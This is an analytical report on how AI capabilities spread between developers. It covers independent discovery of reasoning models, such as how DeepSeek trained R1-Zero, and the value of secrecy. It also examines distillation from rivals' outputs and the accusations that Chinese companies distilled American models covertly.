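Reasoning models are the best-documented recent case of independent discovery. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. Since then, the frontier has risen 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning.

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gave rivals some details of the method. It attributed o1's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. A chart showed o1's score on a mathematics exam rising steadily as OpenAI used more compute for this training and as the model spent longer on each question. OpenAI also published o1-preview's reasoning on several sample problems. It did not disclose the algorithm, the training questions or how it calculated rewards, and it hid the raw reasoning from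 customers, partly for "competitive advantage". In October, OpenAI posted a talk in which three of its researchers again discussed the use of reinforcement learning.

In November 2024, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, published *Tülu 3*. The paper presents a method they called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model gets a reward only when a program finds its answer correct. They described the method as novel. They also cited earlier work that had trained models on the results of running code the models wrote, and acknowledged that their recipe as a whole drew on "partial details from proprietary methods".

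The gains were small. Lambert and colleagues' 8-billion-weight model improved from 84.3 to 87.6 percent on school mathematics problems and from 42.0 to 43.7 percent on harder ones. Their 70-billion-weight model improved by less than a point on the harder set. Its answers during training were limited to 2,048 tokens, which left little room for long reasoning. Lambert and colleagues had published the central idea but had not produced a model like o1, so whether they found "the same technique" depends on whether the term includes the scale at which OpenAI used it.

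Two Chinese companies reached that level on the same day, 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot released Kimi k1.5. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* calls R1 "a surprisingly fast o1 replication". On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, R1 scored 79.8 percent and the full version of o1 scored 79.2.

The Chinese companies' methods differed in ways that make copying unlikely. Moonshot first trained its model on long examples of reasoning, as *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* explains, whereas DeepSeek showed that it could do without them. Moonshot also excluded multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the answer, according to *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), while DeepSeek used 22,000 of them. Neither company could have learned from the other's paper, although both had seen o1.

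### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, to find out whether reasoning could develop without worked examples. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the training in detail:

1. They started from the raw version of DeepSeek-V3, before any post-training. A short instruction told it to write out its reasoning and then give an answer.
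2. The model made 16 attempts at each question. The questions came from mathematics, programming, science and logic, and each had an answer that software could check.
3. A program compared the final answer with the correct one or, for code, ran a set of tests. It gave a reward for a correct answer and another for following the required layout. Nothing judged the reasoning.
4. The software compared each attempt with the others at the same question. If *r*<sub>i</sub> is the reward for attempt *i*, its advantage is *A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean)/(standard deviation), taken over the 16 attempts.
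5. The software adjusted the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It limited the size of each change and penalised the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

Suppose all 16 attempts follow the layout and 4 are correct. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the training strongly reinforces whatever the four correct attempts have in common. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The training therefore works only if the raw model already succeeds occasionally.

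DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each. R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. After about step 8,000, it used the word "wait" far more often when it rechecked a calculation.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To fix this in R1, DeepSeek trained the model on thousands of worked examples before further reinforcement learning. Most of these examples were correct solutions from R1-Zero, rewritten in a clearer style.

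### What R1-Zero proves about independence

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is strong evidence that a developer can train a model to reason at length without copying a rival's reasoning. Its reinforcement learning used only questions, correct answers and the model's own attempts. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on outputs from OpenAI's models, but that would not by itself explain what R1-Zero learned during reinforcement learning.

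OpenAI's models had some influence on the raw model. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3's training text included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI models, though they say DeepSeek did not add them deliberately. The training text extended only to July 2024, two months before the o1 preview, so it should have contained answers from OpenAI's earlier models but no published reasoning from o1.

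DeepSeek also tried the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1. It scored 22.3 percent on the AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own post-trained version. This makes it harder to argue that reinforcement learning merely brought out reasoning the raw model had absorbed from o1. All these accounts of training data come from DeepSeek, but it released R1-Zero's weights, and other researchers have since used the same approach.

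None of this shows that DeepSeek had the idea before it saw o1, though it already had important parts of the idea. In February 2024, seven months before the o1 preview, DeepSeek had published the algorithm that compares a group of attempts. Researchers at Stanford and Google had shown in 2022 that a model could improve by training on its own explanations when they led to correct answers. But the main R1-Zero run came after o1, and so did at least some of the preparation, since one of the models DeepSeek tried on the way, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, came out a week after the preview. It isn't clear whether the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B took place before o1's launch or simply used a model released before it.

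Most likely, DeepSeek was already working in the right direction, and o1 confirmed that this direction was worth much more effort. In the earlier table's terms, R1 was probably a spurred discovery with some reconstruction from hints. In its announcement, OpenAI had named reinforcement learning and shown that more of it helped, which revealed much more than the fact that a machine could solve hard problems.

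### The effect of knowing that something works

News of a success is most useful to a team whose own attempts are failing. DeepSeek's early experiments, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, repeatedly failed to produce meaningful gains on the AIME. As their answers got longer, the models began to repeat themselves. The method worked only when DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion weights or more.

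A team that knew nothing of o1 might reasonably have stopped after the small models failed. Suppose it initially gave the method a 30 percent chance of working on a large model, and that small models would always fail if the method is useless and half the time if it works at larger scale. After the failures, the team's confidence should fall to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.7), or about 18 percent. Once a rival has demonstrated a reasoning model, the team knows that some method works, though not that its own version is right, so it has more reason to try a larger model after a small one fails.

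The final runs were cheap by the standards of the field. R1-Zero took 512 chips about 198 hours, at a cost Guo and colleagues put at $202,000, and all of R1's post-training cost $294,000. These figures exclude the raw model, the failed experiments and the staff. A well-funded company could have afforded the risk without o1's example, so the news of o1 probably mattered more for deciding how to use its best researchers and its strongest raw model.

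Finding the technique didn't give DeepSeek the lead. Full o1 stayed at the top of Epoch's index for just over three months, according to The Decoder, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro displaced it.

### Two gold-level scores in three days

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. It scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Olympiad officials graded DeepMind's answers, while former medallists graded OpenAI's. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had reached only silver level. People had to translate the problems into a formal language for them, and they took up to three days on some problems.

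Two days is far too short for either company to have responded to the other's result, so this case is better evidence than the reasoning models that neither discovery prompted the other. But the contest date may have made the companies look closer than they were, since both would have announced in July even if one had been ready in March. Their equal scores also don't prove that they used the same methods. Both companies credited reinforcement learning and more computation while answering, but neither published enough for outsiders to tell how similar their systems were. They also had the same starting point, since each already had reasoning models and had hired from the other.

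The 2026 case of Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 is even harder to classify. Its skill at building cyberattacks resembled that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Zhipu would have struggled to study Anthropic's model directly, since few outsiders could use it. But Zhipu knew from Anthropic's announcement that such a model was possible, and could use other companies' strong models in the meantime. GLM-5.3 may owe something to independent discovery, but the two models' similar abilities are not enough to show it.

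### How much time secrecy can buy

Secrecy can delay a rival only until the rival finds the method itself. Suppose a competitor would take six months on average to get a technique through leaks alone, and also six months to discover it independently. If each has a constant chance of happening in any month, the competitor will have the technique after three months on average. Stopping every leak would double the company's average lead on that technique to six months. Six months is also Cottier's rough estimate of the delay if OpenAI had kept quiet about GPT-3 and the research behind it.

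A company that also hid the result could push that limit back, at the cost of sales, but it could not stop unprompted discovery.

A technique stops being secret once any rival that has found it publishes it. If a technique has two other finders on average, and each has an even chance of publishing, the probability that at least one publishes is 1 − *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or 63 percent. DeepSeek published how it had trained R1 within about four months of the o1 preview. Secrecy may also increase the number of finders, because researchers continue projects they would have dropped after reading a rival's paper.

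Independent discovery is much less likely to erode a lead when only a few developers can afford the experiments. Suppose each developer able to test an idea has a 30 percent chance of finding it. If at least one of ten such developers finds it, there is an 88 percent chance that another does too. With two developers, the chance is 18 percent. A laboratory that could afford only small models might have concluded from failures like DeepSeek's that the method didn't work. Even at 32 billion weights, the same kind of training reached only 47 percent on the AIME, although a model of that size did much better when DeepSeek trained it on R1's answers.

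Repeating a discovery can take less compute than making it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations to train R1, and offers a speculative figure ten times as high for o1. A technique that first appears to need a very large company's budget may therefore come within reach of smaller companies fairly soon, unless it works only at a scale they cannot afford.

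A lead may also rest on many techniques. If there were ten, each with an independent 69 percent chance that a second company would find it, the chance that all ten would be found again would be only about 2 percent. Even then, a different company might have found each one. A rival doesn't need every technique, because it may have found others that the leader lacks, but a leader with many small secrets is safer from independent discovery than one with a single large secret.

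## Distillation: training on a rival's outputs

In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers routinely distill their own models, because a small student costs less to run than a large teacher. A developer can also narrow a rival's lead by training on the outputs of the rival's product, even without hiring its staff or learning its methods.

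### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the method its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), written at Google. A model calculates a probability for every possible answer, and even the probabilities of wrong answers are informative. For example, an image-recognition model is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. A student model trained to match these probabilities also learns which things resemble each other.

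If the teacher gives option *i* the probability *p*<sub>i</sub> and the student gives it *q*<sub>i</sub>, the student's training reduces the loss

*L* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log *q*<sub>i</sub>

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose a language model has to continue "The nurse called the", and only three words are possible. Each training step moves the student's score for a word in proportion to the difference between the target and the student's current probability.

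| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push, learning from probabilities | Push, learning from the word "doctor" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| surgeon | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| plumber | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.20 | −0.25 |

The student's loss is 0.90, using natural logarithms, and would fall to 0.75 if it matched the teacher exactly. The teacher's probabilities show that the student's probability for "surgeon" is already about right and its probability for "plumber" is far too high. Training on only the word "doctor" would push the student away from both words equally.

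Hinton and colleagues also softened the probabilities during training, so that unlikely options had more influence. They divided the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 become 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when it learned from the correct labels and 74 when it learned from the large network's softened probabilities.

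### Learning from text alone

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that the 2015 method won't work on a rival's service, which normally returns text without the full probabilities. The student can still train on the text as if each word the teacher wrote were the only right one. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) treats this as a second kind of distillation.

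Text can convey the same information, but the distiller has to buy more of it. If the teacher continued the sentence 100 times, it would write "doctor" about 70 times, "surgeon" 25 and "plumber" 5, and training on those 100 answers would have the same average effect on the student as training on the probabilities. In practice, the distiller usually buys answers to many different questions instead, each containing thousands of word choices.

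A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that once an American model has answered a difficult question, a Chinese team can reuse the answer in training (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, 2026). The team pays for each query and keeps its own scarce chips free for other work.

### Answers, tasks and grades

The simplest way to use a teacher model is to collect its worked answers and train a student model to imitate them. AsiaOne describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train a 72-billion-weight model from Alibaba.

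A teacher model can also write tasks for the student to practise on. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists this as a goal of the campaigns the company detected, some of which sought tens of thousands of different tasks for reinforcement learning. Because the student makes its own attempts at these tasks, it may find solutions that the teacher would not. Good tasks are valuable in themselves, since getting the prompts is now often the hardest part of building a set of worked answers, according to Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*.

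The remaining use is grading the student's attempts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a short program can check a sum, but judging whether a large program has been converted to another language without breaking anything takes a very capable model. Grading is expensive because the student keeps producing new attempts. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in its main training run. Grading them with a commercial model would have cost $53,000 at one cent per grade, or $5.3 million at a dollar per grade, which is possible for long tasks. Lambert doubts that Chinese developers can afford the strongest American models as graders at this scale, and thinks the grades would not help much anyway. A developer could instead buy a modest number of grades and use them to train its own grader.

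Developers also use other companies' models for routine work, such as removing errors and duplicates from training data. According to Interconnects, most distillation is of this kind.

### Why imitation is only the start

Reinforcement learning works only if the model already succeeds occasionally, as R1-Zero's raw model did. If a model solves a type of problem once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has only a 1.6 percent chance of containing a success, and nearly all the practice is wasted. If imitating some worked answers raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 81 percent, and the model can learn from most problems.

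A developer can get the same start without a teacher by sampling many attempts from its own model and training on the few that succeed, or by paying experts to write solutions. Both usually cost more than buying answers from another model, though R1-Zero needed neither.

A student trained only by imitation has studied the situations the teacher got into, but its own mistakes take it into different ones. If it has a 2 percent chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each step, it will finish a 50-step task only 36 percent of the time. To learn to avoid or repair its mistakes, it has to practise on its own attempts. According to Interconnects, generating those attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and another model can't generate them for the student.

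According to Interconnects, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 went through one stage of imitation and then three stages of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, agentic work and general use.

### From Alpaca to R1's students

Early models trained on another model's outputs seemed more capable than they were. In March 2023, Rohan Taori and colleagues at Stanford released Alpaca, a Meta model with 7 billion weights that they had further trained on 52,000 instructions and answers from an OpenAI model. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. In a blind comparison, the researchers preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

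Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley tested such models more thoroughly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained students of 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and ability, the training closed little or none of the gap between the raw models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. The students had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which the raters mistook for accuracy. Starting from a better raw model helped far more than adding imitation data.

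DeepSeek got much better results in January 2025, when it trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions to reasoning problems. It gave the students no reinforcement learning. Epoch AI lists their scores, in percent, on two mathematics tests and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
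| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25 percent, and R1 scored 46.5 points above that. The 32-billion-weight student kept 80 percent of this margin, and the smallest student kept only 19 percent. But on MATH, the smallest student kept 86 percent of R1's score. The two smallest students started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, which may partly explain the smallest student's stronger result on MATH.

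Distillation also beat reinforcement learning on models of the same size. With R1-Zero's kind of training, the 32-billion-weight Qwen model reached only 47 percent on the AIME and 55.0 percent on GPQA. The distilled version scored 62.1 percent on GPQA. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that distilling a strong model is an economical way to improve a small one, but that going beyond the best existing models may still require stronger raw models and more reinforcement learning.

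These results are compatible with Gudibande's. R1's students started from much better raw models and had about 4 billion tokens of examples by Epoch AI's estimate, roughly 27 times as many as the Berkeley team used. DeepSeek had also removed wrong solutions, and the examples showed R1's full working. Hugging Face explains that the students learned from R1's text, though Epoch AI describes them as having had access to its probabilities. Any rival with the same text could therefore have trained them.

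### Newer measurements

Most closed models now hide their full reasoning or show only a summary, so several 2026 experiments tested how much a student model loses without it. 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports a test by Anthropic on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. A student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning fixed 80.4 percent of the bugs, while one trained on summaries fixed 71.8 percent. The 8.6-point difference measures the benefit of full reasoning over summaries. Measuring the total gain from distillation would require the student's score before training.

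*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a similar advantage in coding and defensive security work. Its student models also went through a little reinforcement learning, so the benefit of the exact reasoning survived at least some further training. The heavy reinforcement learning that leading models go through might still remove it.

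Some large gains from distillation partly reflect learning how to lay out an answer. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model on the reasoning of small GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its score on school mathematics problems rose from 0.8 percent to between 52 and 55 percent. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3.4 percent. But Meta's post-trained version of the same Llama model scores about 78 percent, so the raw model must have had far more mathematical ability than its 0.8 percent score reflected. On harder problems, training on the reasoning raised the score to between 12 and 16 percent, not much better than the 11 percent from training on questions and final answers.

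Researchers have also used on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes its own answer and the teacher scores every token. The student gets thousands of corrections per attempt, instead of the single reward it would get from reinforcement learning. Hugging Face reports that Alibaba trained small Qwen3 models this way and got better results than with reinforcement learning, using about a tenth of the chip time.

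Distillation seems better at making a student model reliable than at teaching it anything new. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) compared small students before and after on-policy distillation. In all 27 comparisons, the student solved a smaller share of problems with one attempt after distillation than it could with many attempts before. Smaller students remained further below their teachers.

On-policy distillation normally needs the teacher's probabilities, which a rival can't get. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method for long tasks that works without them. The student asks a teacher that returns only text for advice, and training then uses the results of those exchanges to score the student's unaided attempts. The full method scored 59.8 on the researchers' test, compared with 55.4 when the student imitated the advised answers and 52.1 when it learned only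 from its own successes. On this evidence, a rival that can only buy text could still gain from a teacher during later training, although the student tested had just 9 billion weights.

### How much followers gain

Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, in April 2026 that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less compute. Results from models distilled from R1 imply that it cuts compute severalfold on GPQA and at least a hundredfold on MATH. Epoch trusted neither figure as a general estimate, because distilled models can do well on a few tests and badly elsewhere, so it also looked at broader cases. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer weights than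 GPT-5, yet human voters preferred the larger model only about 56 percent of the time.

If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and distillation makes that compute three times as effective, the follower performs as if it had three-tenths of the leader's compute. Epoch doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold gap, and would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than the one it was distilled from kept the same range of abilities. The leader also distils its own models, including unreleased ones, so the follower catches up by less than its full gain from distillation.

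Lambert thinks the effect is real but shrinking. When post-training consisted mostly of imitation, better examples improved the final model a lot. Now imitation is the start of a long process in which reinforcement learning plays a growing part. Lambert expects distillation to help most when a follower enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. The teams behind two open sets of reasoning examples struggled to improve them by switching to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller model worked best. If this holds more generally, followers could learn a good deal from open-weight models, and access to the newest closed models would matter less.

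Anthropic disagrees, and wrote in February 2026 that Chinese developers' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". In October it added in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that foreign developers had used distillation extensively to keep pace. According to AsiaOne, an American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this and called distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls against China, while Lambert helped to build Olmo 3, whose training used distillation.

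Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude. From that figure, Interconnects estimated that two of them, MiniMax and Moonshot, had obtained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve their post-training meaningfully. It called the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. But at the same 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek would have obtained 1.5 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, not much less than the 4 billion used to train the models distilled from R1. Token counts are also a poor measure of the benefit, since answers from an unsuitable teacher model can make a student model worse.

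CNAS argues that the companies would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation weren't worthwhile. It adds that China's market for expert-written data and practice tasks is underdeveloped, so developers may depend on American models instead. The first argument shows only that distillation is worth its price, which is low compared with buying chips. The second is stronger, but a developer that lost access to those models could start paying experts, though this would take some money and time.

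The two camps may partly be measuring different things. Suppose a follower needs three months to get a new skill started and three more to build it up with reinforcement learning. If distillation cuts the first stage to one month, it saves a third of the total time. If reinforcement learning later takes six months, the same two-month saving is only 22 percent of the total. Distillation then contributes a smaller share, as Lambert says, but the two months it saves are still half of a four-month lead.

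People also disagree about whether distillation can produce a model better than its teacher. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models built through covert distillation don't match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, answered that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.1. Interconnects recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once better than its larger Opus model, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. A distilled model can surpass its teacher with enough further training, but its developer then has to supply whatever the teacher lacked.

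### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without distilled data. CNAS says that outsiders have neither the raw model nor the data, and that training at full scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The developers could run smaller versions, and may already have, but they have little reason to publish the results.

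Independent researchers could use an open-weight raw model instead. They would train one copy with a rival's worked answers and one without, then give both increasing amounts of reinforcement learning. If Lambert is right, the performance gap between the copies should shrink with more reinforcement learning. If it stays large, followers depend on rivals' outputs more than Lambert thinks. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment with models of several sizes and test skills that the worked answers did not cover.

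Existing benchmark scores can't show how much Chinese models have gained from distillation. These models come closer to American ones in coding and science than in abstract puzzles, which could mean that coding and science are easier to distil, or that Chinese companies put more effort into them because customers pay for them. SCSP, another Washington think tank, accepts in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that such data cannot separate a developer's own progress from gains due to distillation. Traces of a teacher model's style can't measure those gains either. Some Chinese models have called themselves Claude, which suggests that their training data included Claude's answers but doesn't show how much they learned from them. Counting mentions of distillation in technical reports would also mislead, since many developers in 2026 use distillation to merge several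 of their own specialised models into one.

A sudden loss of access would be better evidence of how much followers depend on distillation. Anthropic estimates that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If distillation is the main reason followers keep up, the models they train from now on should fall further behind, particularly in coding and agentic work, where the accused companies relied on Claude. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask for much the same comparison when they separate China's "homegrown" capabilities from those it derives from the United States, and they call the influence of distillation "plausibly significant".

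One early figure seems to fit the prediction. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) notes that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in early December, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. But Artificial Analysis had made the index harder in late October, and the same model had ranked fourth in the world on the previous version. Moonshot had released the model's weights by 4 November, so it may have collected most of its data before the defences took effect.

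If losing access to distillation did slow followers, the effect would take time to show. In the earlier example of the catch-up equation, the gap settles at 3.5 points with a catch-up rate of 2. If losing distillation halved that rate, the gap would eventually double to 7 points, but after six months it would be only 4.9. That increase of 1.4 points is less than half the margin of error on Epoch's index. Meanwhile, followers could switch to other teachers, and new limits on chip sales could widen the gap on their own. Comparing developers that lost a teacher with similar ones that didn't would remove some of this uncertainty.

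## Accusations of covert distillation and attempts to stop it

OpenAI restricts using its models' outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic forbids it without permission. A developer that breaks such terms while concealing its identity is distilling covertly. Distillation in general is legal, as AsiaOne points out, so an accuser has to show who collected the outputs and what they did with them. The best evidence is in the accuser's customer records, which outsiders can't inspect.

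### The companies' accusations

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not publish the evidence. A model's training data can include answers from OpenAI's models that appear on ordinary web pages, as DeepSeek says V3's did, so a style like ChatGPT's is weak evidence of covert distillation.

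In a memo to members of Congress on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of using "obfuscated methods" to get past its defences, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). OpenAI had linked some accounts to DeepSeek employees, and Just Security reports that employees had written code to access American models. OpenAI also complained about other Chinese developers and university laboratories. That same month, Google disclosed an attack on its Gemini models involving 100,000 queries, according to the national security site Lawfare.

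Anthropic gave the most detail. On 23 February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers.

| Accused | Exchanges | Main targets | Link to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading | Request data traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic work, coding, vision | Request data that matched senior staff's public profiles |
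| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, use of tools | Infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

If Anthropic has described its records accurately, they are strong evidence that people at these companies collected Claude's answers, but weaker evidence of what the companies did with them. Still, some requests are hard to explain as ordinary use. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme, which would produce rewards for reinforcement learning, and to rewrite questions about dissidents and party leaders so that they would satisfy Chinese censors. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

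Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign in a letter dated 10 June to the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext. Alibaba did not immediately respond. That averages about 640,000 exchanges a day in total but only 26 a day per account, no more than an ordinary programmer might make. A limit on each account's use would therefore have done little to stop the campaign.

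### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation that could switch between means of access to avoid detection. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, reported that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew this.

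Moonshot denied the accusation. Researchers objected that Fable had been public for only about two weeks, which is very little time to collect answers, train on them and test the result. Moonshot had almost certainly done most of K3's initial training before Fable came out, so K3 can't be mainly a copy of Fable.

The objection is weaker if Moonshot added distillation only late in K3's post-training. DeepSeek trained the models it distilled from R1 on roughly 4 billion tokens. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, a distiller matching the daily rate that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba could collect that much text in less than a day. Moonshot could have fitted in a short round of training on Fable's answers, though it would have had to work quickly.

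US agencies widened the accusation in September, alleging that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, for Kimi K2 and K3, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The timing objection does not apply to models that had been on sale for months. The wider accusation also fits K3's scores better, because K3 reached a level on Epoch AI's index that the frontier had reached in March, so Moonshot would not have needed a teacher as new as Fable. But outsiders cannot test even this version without the American companies' usage records or Moonshot's training data, neither of which is public.

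China's commerce ministry called the accusations baseless and a double standard. According to the translation in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a spokesperson said that the accusers had ignored how soon Chinese models followed American ones, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET points out that the ministry was both rejecting the accusation and defending distillation as a common practice. Both could be true, but the claim that distillation is common doesn't support the denial. A short interval between releases isn't good evidence of independence either, because a developer can distil a rival's earlier models while building its own.

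### The September advisory

The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the accusation about 18 models in an advisory published on 8 September 2026. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.AI). The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the allegations against each company. For example, Zhipu allegedly took billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning, and Alibaba allegedly used Claude and GPT-5 to improve customer service and agentic work.

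The dates in the case against DeepSeek don't all fit. The agencies tied its campaign to the training of V3 and R1, which DeepSeek released in December 2024 and January 2025. But most of the American models they listed came out later, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5. DeepSeek could have used those only for later versions.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek acknowledged in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Neither omission shows how much V3 relied on American models.

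The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them. SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

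### What Chinese documents add

Reuters reviewed Chinese documents in July 2026 and again in November, when it covered more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne's version of the November review describes an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese, then trained smaller Qwen models on it. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, and used the plans to help train a smaller model to do the coordinating.

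These papers are in one way better evidence than the accusations, because the researchers were describing their own work. But most of that work was narrow. GPT-4o was almost two years old when the Meituan paper came out, and nobody could reach the frontier by copying GPT-4o's plans for one kind of task. Similarly, a small model trained for a single military job may matter a great deal for security, but it isn't evidence that distillation keeps Moonshot or DeepSeek close to Anthropic. Alibaba's paper is more relevant because Alibaba also builds leading models, though the paper was also about smaller ones.

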